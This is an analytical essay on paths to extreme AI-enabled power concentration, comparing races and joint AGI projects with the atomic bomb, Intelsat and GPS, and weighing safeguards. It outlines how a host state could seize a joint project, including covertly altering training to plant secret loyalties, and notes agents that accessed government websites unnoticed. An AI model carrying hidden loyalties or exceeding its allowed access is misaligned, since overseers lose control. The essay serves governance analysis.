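*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter on 26 November 2026, estimates a roughly 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future.

The figure applies only if superintelligence arrives this century and AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Neither is certain. OpenAI confirmed in September that its agents had accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and Görgen reports that the company had not noticed. Someone who put the chance of both conditions being true at 50% would get an overall figure of 11.5%, plus whatever risk remained if either was false.

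Presidents, prime ministers and other national leaders play a part in most of that 23%. One of the two largest routes is that an authoritarian state pulls ahead of its democratic rivals in AI, and the other is that a democracy's president or prime minister teams up with a top AI company. Routes that depend on the leader of an AI company total only about 8%, mainly because the company's home government could see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

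For the same reason, heads of government are the larger worry. A government can restrain a company, but no domestic institution can restrain a government with comparable force. The second of the two largest routes is particularly hard to block because the government, the company's most powerful overseer, would be its partner.

The author warns that the ranges are wide and that the numbers combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. They are best read as one informed person's judgement. The ranking of the routes is probably more useful than the total, because it rests on an argument that readers can examine. The threshold of 25 people is plausible, since the 15 people at the top of Anthropic would fall below it.

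### What still restrains each project

For now, no AI company is nearly as powerful as a large state. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz. At that rate it would earn about $67 billion a year, less than 0.1% of world output. The company has no army, and governments can reach the data centres where it runs its models, most of which belong to other companies.

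Several institutions also limited one another in 2026. In the disputes over Fable 5 and military use, neither Anthropic nor the government got everything it wanted, and rivals with similar models kept any one company from dictating terms to customers.

Staff can also restrain a project's leaders. When OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman in 2023, most employees threatened to quit, and he returned as CEO within days. Large projects need thousands of engineers, security workers and suppliers, any of whom might report a plot. Anyone trying to give a model secret loyalties would have to get past the people who train and test it.

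These restraints all take time, however. The Pentagon labelled Claude a supply chain risk in March. Judges made interim rulings within weeks but did not decide whether the designations were lawful until August and September. Six months is quick for a lawsuit, but at ten times today's pace of research it would equal five years of progress. The restraints also depend on conditions that a race could end: that rivals have similar models, that projects need their staff, and that governments can manage without any one supplier.

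### A race under way and a race won

Suppose three labs are equally capable and ten people run each one. Thirty people make the decisions about frontier AI, and no group can overrule the other two. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index of concentration is about 3,330 for capability. If one lab gets so far ahead that the others no longer matter, the index rises to 10,000 and the number of decision-makers falls to ten, even if no lab changes its internal rules.

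The checks that come from having close rivals disappear at the same time. Competitors can no longer judge the leader's model, because their own are too weak to test it. Employees who object have no comparable project to join, and AI may already be doing their work. Customers can still buy other models, but not for tasks that require the best one.

How suddenly this could happen depends on the pace of progress. A four-month lead is small at today's pace. If progress were ten times faster, the same lead would equal more than three years of today's progress, which might put the leader out of reach. If progress stays gradual, Katzke and Futerman's argument about rivals keeping up suggests that the race could continue for a long time without a winner. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that power gained through AI would probably reinforce itself, since its holders could use it to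 secure their position. A single winner might therefore be much harder to challenge after a year than at first.

Outsiders might not notice that the race was over if the winner kept its best model in-house. They would still count several companies with frontier models on the market, even though the winner's unreleased model was more capable than any of those models.

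## Who gets to use the AI under a joint project and under a race?

A single winner could keep its best model in-house and still sell everyone else a good one. So could a joint project. Four questions help to grade what any builder offers to outsiders:

- Admission: who can use the model?
- Lag: how far does it trail the best model that exists?
- Terms: what does it cost, and what can people do with it?
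- Withdrawal: can anyone take it away again?

### Three kinds of access

These examples from late 2026 show how differently the answers can turn out:

| | Paid online service (Claude Fable 5.2) | Vetted-partner programme (Project Glasswing) | Open-weight model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | Anyone who pays and meets Anthropic's conditions | Organisations that Anthropic selects, with the government now involved | Anyone with enough hardware, or the money to rent it |
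| Lag | None behind other models on sale | Sometimes ahead of anything on sale | About three months behind the best model on sale |
| Terms | Anthropic sets prices and blocks some uses | Defensive security work | Users can adapt the model, and its developer cannot monitor them |
| Withdrawal | Possible within hours | Possible, one partner at a time | Impossible for copies that people have downloaded |

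An online service is the easiest to join, but the seller can change the terms. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June with limits meant to keep Chinese AI labs out. According to *Claude Fable 5 curbs* (Constantin, 2026), the fiercest complaints came from Western researchers, and the company made concessions within days. In October, it restricted users' ability to edit their conversation history. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic said others were sending Claude huge numbers of requests to copy its reasoning. A government can also end the service overnight, as the June cutoff showed.

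A partner programme can give a small group access to AI capabilities before the public has them. Glasswing partners got Mythos Preview in April, about a month before OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it.

Access that does well on one test often does poorly on another. A developer is more willing to share its best model if it can choose the users and cut them off. Users can keep open-weight models, but these usually come out later. The best choice depends on the user. A bank under attack from hackers needs the strongest model available, but a hospital that uses AI to write letters to patients may prefer a weaker one that nobody can take away.

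### Do competitors have to sell good models?

Hadshar and Davidson argue in a paper for Forethought that competition gives people much better access to AI than a monopoly would. A company with rivals loses customers if it charges too much or sells an outdated model, so it has to sell better products sooner, to more people and at lower prices. A single project has no competitors, so it can charge high prices or sell nothing at all. They think such limited access would leave the rest of the world much less powerful, because they expect future AI to let people improve their lives far more than today's chatbots do.

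Recent prices fit the argument. Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026) compares the strongest model that buyers can get at each level of spending. Open-weight models were the strongest at 41% of spending levels in June but at only 3% by the end of October. Closed models became better value while cheap open models were competing for the same customers. Part of the change may be due to higher prices for open models, though. The Chinese company DeepSeek more than doubled its price for generated text in August, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

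However, competition forces a company only to match what its rivals sell. Suppose the leader has an in-house model that scores 200 on some test, and the best rival product scores 170. The leader can win customers with a model that scores 175 and keep the better one for itself. The rival may also have a stronger model in-house and face the same choice. The further ahead the leader gets, the more it can hold back without losing sales.

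Competitors have at least three reasons to do so.

**Security.** Anthropic kept Mythos Preview to vetted partners so that defenders would have a head start on attackers. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that this head start ended within about five months, when the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that can also build complete attacks by itself. Competition widened access in this case, but not everyone benefited. Bogaart and colleagues report that in a controlled test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 broke into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, working out the attacks from repairs that had not yet reached users.

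**Government pressure.** A government can also ask a company to hold a model back, as Washington asked OpenAI to do with GPT-5.6 in June.

**In-house use.** A model that speeds up AI research gives its developer a larger advantage if rivals cannot use it. Selling access also lets competitors train their own models on its answers. But a company that holds back its best model gives up revenue, which the frontier labs need to rent chips. A joint project that governments paid for would have less need to sell access.

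Hadshar and Davidson's argument is therefore strongest for ordinary commercial models in a close race, and weaker for models that are dangerous or could help one builder pull ahead.

### Open-weight models as a fallback

People who lose access to closed models can switch to open ones, if good enough ones exist. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag by taking the day a model's weights became public and counting back to the first day that a closed model on sale had an equal or better score. These are some of the results:

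| Open-weight model | Developer | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (United States) | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon (United States) | 175 days |

A downloaded model doesn't improve by itself, so its lag grows by a day every day. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo was 177. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the lag behind the best existing model is longer.

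Open-weight models also lag further behind in some fields. On cybersecurity tasks, the best one trails by six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. A foreign bank that lost access to Mythos would therefore have a worse substitute than a foreign software company that lost access to Fable.

For much everyday work, a model that is a few months old is good enough. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and other tasks that brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annual revenue. Shen (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* that the June cutoff gave Chinese companies an opening by raising doubts about whether customers could rely on American services.

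#### The cost of running an open model

The strongest open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, according to *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026). Smaller models run on a single chip but score well below the best. In a survey of about 1,400 developers published by Mozilla, the most common complaint about open models was the cost of computing and infrastructure (27%), while 17% complained that the models weren't good enough. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, so it has a reason to stress problems that money and better tools could solve.

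Many users instead pay a hosting company to run an open model for them. One such company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, which Cloutier and colleagues note is twice what OpenAI's API handled in late March. A host can cut off a customer, and a government can order it to. But the customer can take the same model to another host, perhaps in another country, which is impossible with Claude. The main obstacle is that most of the world's AI chips are in the United States, so hosts elsewhere might not have enough to serve everyone at once.

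#### Who supplies the next one?

Mozilla reports that seven of the ten most used models in August on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, were Chinese and open-weight. Chinese developers have practical reasons to release their weights. They lack the chips to serve large numbers of customers while also training new models, and open releases bring them attention, investors and staff.

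China's government could stop Chinese companies from offering their most advanced models abroad. Officials from its Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to these models, including open ones, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The restrictions might apply only to future models. In August, Webster found that China had not yet decided how to balance openness against security, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was released in November. The US government could also restrict the use of Chinese models. By mid-October it had no general ban on Chinese open-weight models, Zhou reports, but there were bans on government purchases.

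Amazon's Ergo is a recent American alternative, but it lags about three months further behind. If every developer stopped releasing weights, the models people had already downloaded would keep working but would fall further behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, would be about 15 months behind by December 2027.

A joint monopoly could cause that, because new open-weight frontier models would appear only if the project released its own weights. Small developers could still improve their methods and train better models below the legal limit on computing power, so the fallback would not disappear at once, but it would probably fall further behind each year.

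### How could a monopoly be made to share?

Forethought's paper contains several ideas for giving people good access without several competing builders. The most ambitious is to limit the project to initial training and safety testing:

1. The project trains a general model on a very large amount of data.
2. It tests whether the model could help cause a catastrophe.
3. It gives several private companies access to models that are nearly as good as its best.
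4. The companies adapt these models for particular uses and compete to sell them.

One builder would then supply many sellers. Competition among them would keep prices down and give people a choice of products, such as versions for hospitals or small firms. Other rules could stop the project from lobbying politicians, buying advertisements or investing in the media.

This would improve admission and terms but do less for the other two tests. The project would still decide how good a model the companies received, and it could cut them all off at once. It would also have to do some training beyond the first stage, to test its models properly and to make AI researchers for its own use, so it could have much better AI in-house than any of the companies could sell.

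The governments that own the project would have to enforce its limits. The companies could help, since they would quickly notice if the project gave them outdated models or favoured one of their competitors. But they would depend on the project for their next model and might be afraid to complain. A law that let them sue would strengthen their position, at least in countries whose courts could give orders to the project.

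A more general weakness, which Hadshar and Davidson point out, is that a monopoly would share good models only because of a policy its owners could reverse, whereas a company in a competitive market has to sell them to survive.

#### Cheap access to nearly the best models

Another rule would require the leading developer to sell cheap API access to models close to the state of the art. Hadshar and Davidson suggest this for a private company that is far ahead, but governments could apply it to a joint project too. A regulator would have to inspect the developer's in-house models to know whether the models on sale were close to the state of the art. In a race, a government could impose the rule on a company, but in a joint monopoly, the governments enforcing the rule would also own the project and profit from high prices.

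The wording of such a rule matters a great deal if progress speeds up. Hadshar and Davidson measure closeness by effective FLOP, the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. Suppose the leader's effective FLOP grows tenfold each year. A rule that outsiders get models no more than six months old would give them models trained with about 3.2 times less effective FLOP than the leader's (the square root of 10). If progress became ten times faster, effective FLOP would grow tenfold five times in six months, and the same rule would give outsiders models trained with 100,000 times less. A rule that fixed the gap at a factor of ten would avoid this problem because outsiders' models would have to improve as fast as the leader's.

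They propose that factor of ten for a third rule, which would require the leader to sell the weights of its slightly older models to other AGI projects. This rule is the easiest of the three to enforce after the fact, because a buyer that has the weights can keep them without anyone's help. But it suits a race with a runaway leader better than a joint monopoly, which would have banned the other projects that might buy the weights.

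### What would non-members get?

MacAskill's draft for Forethought makes promises to countries that stay outside "Intelsat for AGI" but remain in good standing. Besides keeping to the limit on training, such a country must not launch cyberattacks or other aggression against members. In return, it would receive:

- API access to some of the project's models, and the right to trade in products that AI helped develop
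- a share of the profits
- a commitment that the project will not use AI to violate its sovereignty
- a fair share of any resources that AI makes newly valuable

The promise of access is weaker in the treaty text than in MacAskill's summary, which offers "cheap restricted API access". The treaty lets countries buy access to whatever models the project chooses to offer, but it sets no price and no maximum lag. Only members have the right to buy frontier chips, so a non-member could have trouble running even an open-weight model on its own territory and would then depend on the project's servers.

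Most people's share of the profits would be modest. If 190 countries were in good standing and the project made $1 trillion a year, a country with 1% of the world's population would hold about 0.076% of the equity and receive about $760 million, or roughly $9 per person. If AGI made the project's profits 100 times larger, the payment would be about $900 per person, which would matter a great deal in a poor country.

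Non-members could do little to enforce any of this. The treaty lists influence over the project's decisions as a benefit for members. The members decide whether a country is in good standing and what to do if the project breaks its promises. Under the founders' rule, the United States could not expel a country alone, but it could block any punishment of itself. A country that felt cheated could leave and train its own models, but it would lose its AI trade just when it needed chips.

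A non-member's best protection might be a founder that wanted to help it. Japan, for example, might defend the access of a country where Japanese companies do a lot of business. A non-member could also buy equity and join, which would give it a vote, though probably a small one.

### How much power does access give without authority?

Access to a model gives people some power, because they can do more work, protect their own computers and compete with those who have worse tools. But it doesn't let them decide how others use the model.

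They are also affected by decisions that someone else made in training. Webster notes, for example, that Chinese open-weight models have some political restrictions built in. People who download the weights can try to train these out, but those who use a model through an online service usually cannot.

Users can still influence a developer if they can complain publicly or leave. Western researchers had no vote at Anthropic in June, but the company changed its limits on Fable 5 after they objected. Customers of a joint monopoly could also complain, but they would have no better developer to switch to.

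Intelligence Rising, a simulation game, offers some evidence about people who lack both capability and authority. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. In a typical game, eight to twelve people formed four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies. Each turn, every team chose two policy actions and what AI research to do, without knowing the other teams' choices. A facilitator then decided what happened, sometimes by rolling dice.

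The most relevant result comes from games that were earlier and less structured than those 43. The designers had tried adding other kinds of teams. Those with neither advanced AI research capacity nor the remit to govern such research had few actions available and tended not to affect the outcome significantly. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention this in a footnote, but don't say how many games there were or describe the teams.

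In quite a few of the 43 later games, the side that was losing the race attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its most advanced AI. The facilitators came to believe that agreements guaranteeing other states' autonomy were often necessary for a good outcome, which supports including a promise like MacAskill's. But they had no good answer for how to stop the winner from breaking its word. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or build the AI together, teams often defected.

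This evidence is limited. The three facilitators helped design the game and wrote about it. They completed a record of events for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players were young, educated people from Europe and North America, and many worked on AI or were training to. The footnote's result is especially open to doubt because the facilitators decided what each action achieved. If they expected a small country to have little influence, they might have given its actions little effect.

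Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the game also handled open-weight developers poorly. A country without a frontier lab may have more options if it can download a model three months behind the best one than it would in a game where only four teams have advanced AI.

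## What became of shared authority in earlier technology projects?

Unlike players in a simulation game, real governments had something to lose if an agreement failed when they decided how far to share authority over the atomic bomb, communications satellites and satellite navigation. The United States held most of the capability in all three cases, so they show how one host treated its partners, mostly during the Cold War, and another host might behave differently.

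### Britain's veto over the atomic bomb

Britain started the world's first project to design an atomic bomb. In 1940, the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Birmingham, calculated that a few kilograms of uranium-235 could explode with the power of thousands of tons of dynamite. British scientists then helped persuade the United States to begin the Manhattan Project in 1942. Producing the uranium and plutonium required enormous factories, which Britain could not afford in wartime, so the United States built them in Tennessee and Washington State.

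In the *Quebec Agreement* (19 August 1943), Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill set the terms of their partnership on the atomic bomb. They promised never to use it against each other and not to tell third parties about it unless both agreed. They also promised not to use it against anyone else "without each other's consent", which gave Britain a veto over the use of a weapon it could not build.

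Britain's right to learn how to build an atomic bomb was much weaker. Scientists could exchange information freely only with people working on the same part of the research. A joint committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian had to approve each arrangement for sharing information about the large plants. Yet plant design was the knowledge Britain would most need to build its own bomb. Churchill also let the American president set the terms on which Britain could benefit commercially from atomic energy after the war.

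On 4 July 1945, twelve days before the first atomic test, Britain's representative, Field Marshal Henry Maitland Wilson, told the joint committee that his government agreed to the bomb's use against Japan. Churchill had approved this without discussion in the full cabinet. American leaders then chose the targets and dates, with the British physicist William Penney among their technical advisers.

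The United States therefore kept its promise without having to give anything up, because Britain wanted the same thing. Nobody found out whether it would have accepted a British refusal. The bombs, aircraft and crews were all American, so Britain had no physical means of stopping the attack.

### How Britain lost its veto

In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill had also agreed to continue full collaboration after the war. Roosevelt died seven months later, and American officials could not find their copy of the agreement. Someone had filed it with naval documents, apparently misled by the project's British code name, "Tube Alloys".

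Neither agreement had gone to Congress. In 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which ended nearly all sharing of atomic information with foreign countries and made no exception for Britain. The Act cut Britain off from American methods but left the British veto in place, at least on paper.

Leading US senators were appalled to learn in 1947 that Britain could veto the use of American atomic weapons. Britain, which was short of money and hoping that Congress would approve Marshall Plan aid, gave up the veto on 7 January 1948. In return, it got limited exchanges of information in nine areas, and the president no longer controlled its commercial use of atomic energy. The United States also got a larger share of the uranium ore that the two countries had been buying together.

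Britain soon had reason to want back its veto over the use of the bomb. In November 1950, President Harry Truman told reporters that his government was considering using the bomb in Korea. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, flew to Washington but obtained only a statement that Truman wished to keep him informed. Britain secured more say over weapons on its own territory. In January 1952, the two governments agreed that the use of American air bases in Britain in an emergency would be a joint decision.

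The veto had depended on a secret agreement between two leaders. Within two years one had died and the other had left office, and Congress had never accepted the agreement. A public treaty approved by the Senate would have been harder to abandon, although Congress could still have passed a conflicting law.

### What changed when Britain built its own bomb

A small group of British ministers decided on 8 January 1947 to build an atomic bomb. They worried that the United States would withdraw from Europe again and that Britain would lose its standing as a great power. The end of American cooperation was another reason. Penney led the weapon design, so Britain benefited from methods its scientists had learned in the Manhattan Project. Britain tested its first bomb off the coast of Australia on 3 October 1952.

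The ministers had hoped that a successful test would revive the partnership, but it didn't. A month later the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, which left Britain years behind again. Britain tested its own hydrogen bomb in November 1957. The following summer, Congress changed the law to allow closer cooperation with allies that had independently made "substantial progress" on atomic weapons, which in practice meant Britain. The two governments signed a Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958 and began exchanging designs and materials.

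Britain regained access to American methods partly through its own capability and partly because of Sputnik, the first satellite. After the Soviet Union launched it in October 1957, Washington had more use for allied scientists. But Congress had made access depend on what an ally could already build. Britain did not regain its veto over American bombs.

### Intelsat's first voting rules

Intelsat, the model for MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", began with a similar imbalance. In the early 1960s, only the United States had both advanced communications satellites and rockets that could launch them for other countries. In 1962, Congress created a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), to represent the country in a worldwide satellite system.

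American officials first thought of making a separate deal with each foreign government, according to Pelton's *Comsat, Intelsat, and the Start of the Global Commercial Space Communications Industry* (2025). The Europeans negotiated as a bloc and insisted on an international organisation. They had considered threatening to build a rival satellite system but lacked the technology, as Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains.

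Members signed the founding agreement on 20 August 1964. It gave each member a quota that set its share of the costs, the ownership and the votes (HMSO, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, 1966). The negotiators based the quotas on estimated telephone traffic. The United States, through Comsat, had 61.0%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. Fifteen smaller members shared the other 18.4%.

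Comsat could pass ordinary decisions alone. Fourteen kinds of decision, including the choice of satellite, budgets, large contracts and prices, needed 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member held. At the start, that meant Comsat's 61 points plus 12.5 from others:

- France and West Germany together had 12.2 points, so even with both of them Comsat fell just short.
- The European members had 30.5 points in total. If they all refused, only Canada, Australia and Japan were left, with 8.5 points, and the proposal failed.
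- If members were still deadlocked after 60 days over certain decisions needed to get the first satellites working, the requirement fell from 12.5 points to 8.5.

The lower figure, 8.5 points, was exactly what Canada, Australia and Japan held together. Washington had insisted on inviting those three countries as a counterweight to Europe. But every new member reduced the existing quotas in proportion, so after the first country joined, the three fell below 8.5 points and Comsat needed at least one more partner.

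The agreement also protected the American majority. New members could take no more than 17% in total, so their joining could not reduce the American share from 61% to less than about 50.6% (83% of 61%).

### An American manager and American suppliers

Comsat also managed the system day to day, and one of its vice-presidents, John Johnson, chaired the committee that made the main decisions. Pelton, who worked for Johnson, describes the committee's first serious dispute. NASA needed satellite links for its crewed space flights and offered to pay for a slightly improved version of the first satellite. Reinhold Steiner, the Swiss representative, objected that this would delay a much larger satellite that many European countries could use. Johnson persuaded the members, and Intelsat built NASA's satellite first.

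According to Forethought, most votes were unanimous. Comsat may have usually compromised, or the others may have seen no point in opposing it. The Steiner dispute fits the second explanation better, but it is a single case, recalled by someone who was on Comsat's side.

The distribution of contracts shows more clearly who benefited. The agreement required Intelsat to spread work among members roughly according to their quotas, but only when competing bids were equally good. American companies had a long lead and usually made the best bids. In 1972, the United States supplied 52% of Intelsat's capital and received 92% of its spending.

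The other members did get a working service. Intelsat launched its first satellite, Early Bird, in April 1965 and reached every inhabited continent by July 1969. Its yearly charge for a telephone circuit fell from $64,000 to $10,000 by the early 1980s, even though Intelsat had little competition for much of that time. The members who set this charge also paid it, so they had a reason to keep it low. Telephone callers had no such influence, and Pelton says that many of the national telephone monopolies that resold Intelsat's service kept their own prices high.

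### How the American share fell

The 1964 rules were temporary, and the agreement required members to start negotiating permanent ones by 1969. According to Forethought's history, both sides expected the American lead to shrink. The United States agreed to have a weaker position later in exchange for speed and control over the first big choices, above all what kind of satellite to use.

The new rules were due to take effect by 1 January 1970, but the old ones had no expiry date. Talks ran from February 1969 to May 1971, and two-thirds of the members then had to approve the result. The permanent agreement came into force on 12 February 1973, so Comsat kept its majority for three more years.

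The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) tied each member's investment to its use of the satellites and changed the voting rules. No member of the new board could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the other members divided any excess equally. The board could settle an important question with the support of either at least four members holding two-thirds of the votes or all but three members, however few votes they held.

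The second route ended the American veto. If the United States had 40% of the votes and opposed a plan, the other members could not reach two-thirds, but they could still pass the plan if no more than two of them sided with the United States.

| Date | American share | What Comsat could do alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 61.0% of investment and votes | Pass ordinary decisions and block any decision |
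| 1972 | 52% of capital | The same |
| From February 1973 | Investment according to use, with votes capped at 40% | Neither pass nor block an important decision |
| 1996 | 19% of investment | The same |

The 1996 figure comes from GAO, the agency that audits the US government for Congress. Comsat was still the largest owner, but its share had fallen as other countries used the system more. Some American traffic had also moved elsewhere. For example, calls between Hawaii and the mainland moved to an American domestic satellite in July 1976, according to a company history, COMSAT (1978).

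Comsat also lost its role as manager when its contract ended in February 1979. Intelsat had to invite bids from companies around the world. Members could set up separate satellite systems after consulting Intelsat, which could advise against a rival system but not forbid it.

Some of Europe's leverage came from outside the voting rules. In 1967, France and West Germany agreed to build their own communications satellite, Symphonie. The following year its directors asked NASA to launch it, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. The United States eventually agreed, but only if Symphonie remained experimental and did not compete with Intelsat. That condition was one reason European governments developed the Ariane rocket, which first flew in 1979. According to Pelton, they also wanted to sell launches to Intelsat, and later did.

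The United States also gave up less than the falling percentages suggest. The 1971 agreement did not apply to satellites built solely for national security, so the Pentagon kept its own. By the 1990s, Intelsat was losing business to fibre-optic cables and private satellite companies, and its members privatised it in 2001.

### GPS and Galileo

Foreign governments have never had a vote in how the Global Positioning System (GPS) is run. The US military began developing it in 1973 and still runs it, but anyone with a receiver can use it free of charge. A receiver works out its position by timing signals from at least four satellites and sends nothing back, so the military can't see who is using the system or cut off an individual user.

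American officials worried that enemies would use GPS to guide weapons, so in 1990 they introduced "selective availability", which made the timing of the civilian signal slightly wrong. A radio signal travels about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so a clock error of 100 billionths of a second makes a satellite seem 30 metres nearer or further away than it is. Civilian receivers were typically accurate to only about 100 metres. Military receivers had secret keys that let them remove the error.

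Users soon found a way around the restriction. A ground station whose exact position is known can measure the error and broadcast a correction to nearby receivers. The US Coast Guard ran a network of these stations for ships, so one part of the government was correcting errors that another part had introduced. The military temporarily switched the errors off during the Gulf crisis of 1990 because it had sent many troops to the region with civilian receivers.

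On 1 May 2000, President Bill Clinton ended selective availability, the deliberate degradation of the civilian GPS signal, which made that signal up to ten times more accurate. The United States could still jam GPS in a particular region. In 2007 it decided to buy its next generation of satellites without selective availability. That protected foreign users better than Clinton's order, which a later president could have quickly reversed.

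European transport ministers approved Galileo, a rival to GPS, in March 2002. Europe wanted a system under civilian control that no foreign military could switch off, and it wanted the contracts for its own companies. Poor accuracy cannot have been the main reason, because the civilian GPS signal had already been accurate for almost two years.

The United States at first objected to Galileo, Europe's planned satellite navigation system, partly because its signal would overlap with a new military GPS signal. The United States could not then have jammed Galileo without disrupting its own military signal. In 2004 the two sides agreed on signals that avoided this problem and let one receiver use both systems. Europe had not yet launched a Galileo satellite, but its credible, funded plan to build the system had been enough to get the United States to negotiate.

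Galileo began its first services in December 2016, more than 14 years after the ministers approved it. It made an American cutoff of GPS less dangerous, but it gave Europe no say over how GPS was run.

Galileo is itself a joint project, and Britain's experience shows what a member can lose by leaving. British taxpayers had helped pay for it, and British companies had built important parts. After Britain decided to leave the European Union, it lost its role in the project's security work and its access to the encrypted signal for governments. It considered building its own system but dropped the plan in 2020. British phones still use Galileo's open signal, which the European Union can't withhold from one country's users.

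### What carries over to AI?

Partners gained a lot from being able to build the technology themselves. Britain regained American atomic cooperation after testing its own weapons, and Europe got an agreement on navigation signals by funding Galileo. But neither gained authority over the American technology. Only Intelsat's members gained that authority, and their treaty had required a renegotiation from the start.

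This is awkward for a joint monopoly, which would forbid its members to build frontier models of their own. Members would have to rely on promises written into the treaty and on other leverage, such as chipmaking equipment. They start with more of that leverage than Intelsat's members had in 1964, when the United States needed foreign radio frequencies and ground stations but little foreign technology.

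AI also differs from all three technologies in ways that make the comparison less certain.

Britain's scientists brought home valuable knowledge in 1945, but they still had to build factories before they had a bomb. Software can be copied, so a member that left an AI project with the model's weights could run the model as soon as it had enough chips. If members had copies, a cutoff by the host would be much less effective, but a spy or a careless member could also spread a dangerous model much more easily.

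AI matters in every sector, whereas Intelsat mostly carried calls and television. Intelsat's founders could list fourteen important kinds of decision because they knew roughly what a satellite would do. People drafting an AI treaty would find it much harder to write a complete list. They also could not easily exclude military uses the way Intelsat's members did, because the same model might write software for a bank and plan an attack. A country that lost access might lose it in its hospitals, banks and armed forces at the same time.

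Britain took almost six years to build an atomic bomb after deciding to do so. Intelsat's members waited eight and a half years for permanent voting rules, and the United States lost little by the delay. AI changes fast, and if progress speeds up, even a much shorter delay could let the host build a lead that its partners could never close. An AI treaty could give its temporary voting rules a fixed expiry date, which Intelsat's lacked. It would also need fallback rules in case talks on permanent ones fail. Otherwise, when the temporary rules expired, the host would still have the data centres and the other members would have no votes.

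## Can safeguards keep authority shared once one project holds the capability?

Britain's veto under the Quebec Agreement was never tested, so nobody knows whether it could have stopped an American atomic attack. The members of a joint AGI project would have the same doubt about their votes. The host state has police and soldiers close to the data centres, the contractor's staff train the models, and the project's leaders give those staff their daily orders. Any of the three could ignore a vote if nobody had the means to stop them, and their control of the capability would give them authority that the treaty never granted.

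### How might a host state take over?

Suppose a joint project has just built AGI and the host government decides to keep it. It would have to do five things:

1. Take control of the data centres on its territory, by court order or by force.
2. Get a copy of the weights that it can run.
3. Keep enough chips working while the other members try to shut them down.
4. Make the model follow its orders instead of the project's rules.
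5. Reject the other members' claims and withstand whatever they do in response.

The contractor or the project's leaders already work inside the data centres, so they could secretly alter the model's training. The members might then go on voting without knowing that their votes no longer mattered.

| Safeguard | Step it makes harder | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres in several countries | 1 | The host still has half the hardware |
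| Splitting the key to the weights | 2 | The weights are readable while the model runs |
| Kill switches | 3 | The host may have other chips |
| A ban on loyalty to one country or person | 4 | Anyone with the weights can retrain the model |
| Control of chip supplies | 5 | Chips already installed keep working |
| Outside inspection | All, by giving early warning | The host can expel the inspectors |

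### Data centres in several countries

MacAskill's plan for Forethought would put only half of the project's computing power in the United States, so an American seizure could not capture all of it. But if the project had three to ten times the computing power a leading company would otherwise have, in line with its planned training runs, the American half would still be 1.5 to 5 times as much as that company's.

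If the data centres abroad also had working copies of the model, the more useful effect would be to give the remaining founders an AGI of their own to help defend them. But eight governments would share that half, about 6% each on average, and would have to pool it quickly while the host was already using its half.

Every extra site also gives spies another place where they could steal the weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) instead recommends keeping a model's weights in very few places, with security that other parties can check. It warns that protection against the most capable states could take many years to develop.

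### Splitting the key to the weights

MacAskill also suggests encrypting the weights so that nobody can unlock them unless two-thirds of the founders agree. A footnote in Forethought's newsletter version names a workable method published by the cryptographer Adi Shamir. The project would encrypt the weights with a secret number, called a key, and split the key among the founders.

In a small example, any two of three members can recover the number 7. The number is hidden in a random straight line that has height 7 at x = 0, such as y = 7 + 3x. The first member receives the line's height at x = 1, which is 10, the second its height at x = 2, which is 13, and the third its height at x = 3, which is 16. Two points determine a line, so any two members can work out its height at x = 0. One member alone cannot, because a line from any starting height could pass through that member's point.

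For six of nine founders, a random polynomial of degree five replaces the line:

q(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Here s is the key, and a computer picks the other five numbers at random. The first founder receives q(1), the second q(2), and so on up to q(9). Six points fix a polynomial of degree five, so any six founders can work out q(0), which is s. Five founders learn nothing about s, because for every possible value of s, exactly one such polynomial passes through their five points, and every value remains equally likely. Shamir (1979) makes this strictly true in *How to Share a Secret* by doing the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number.

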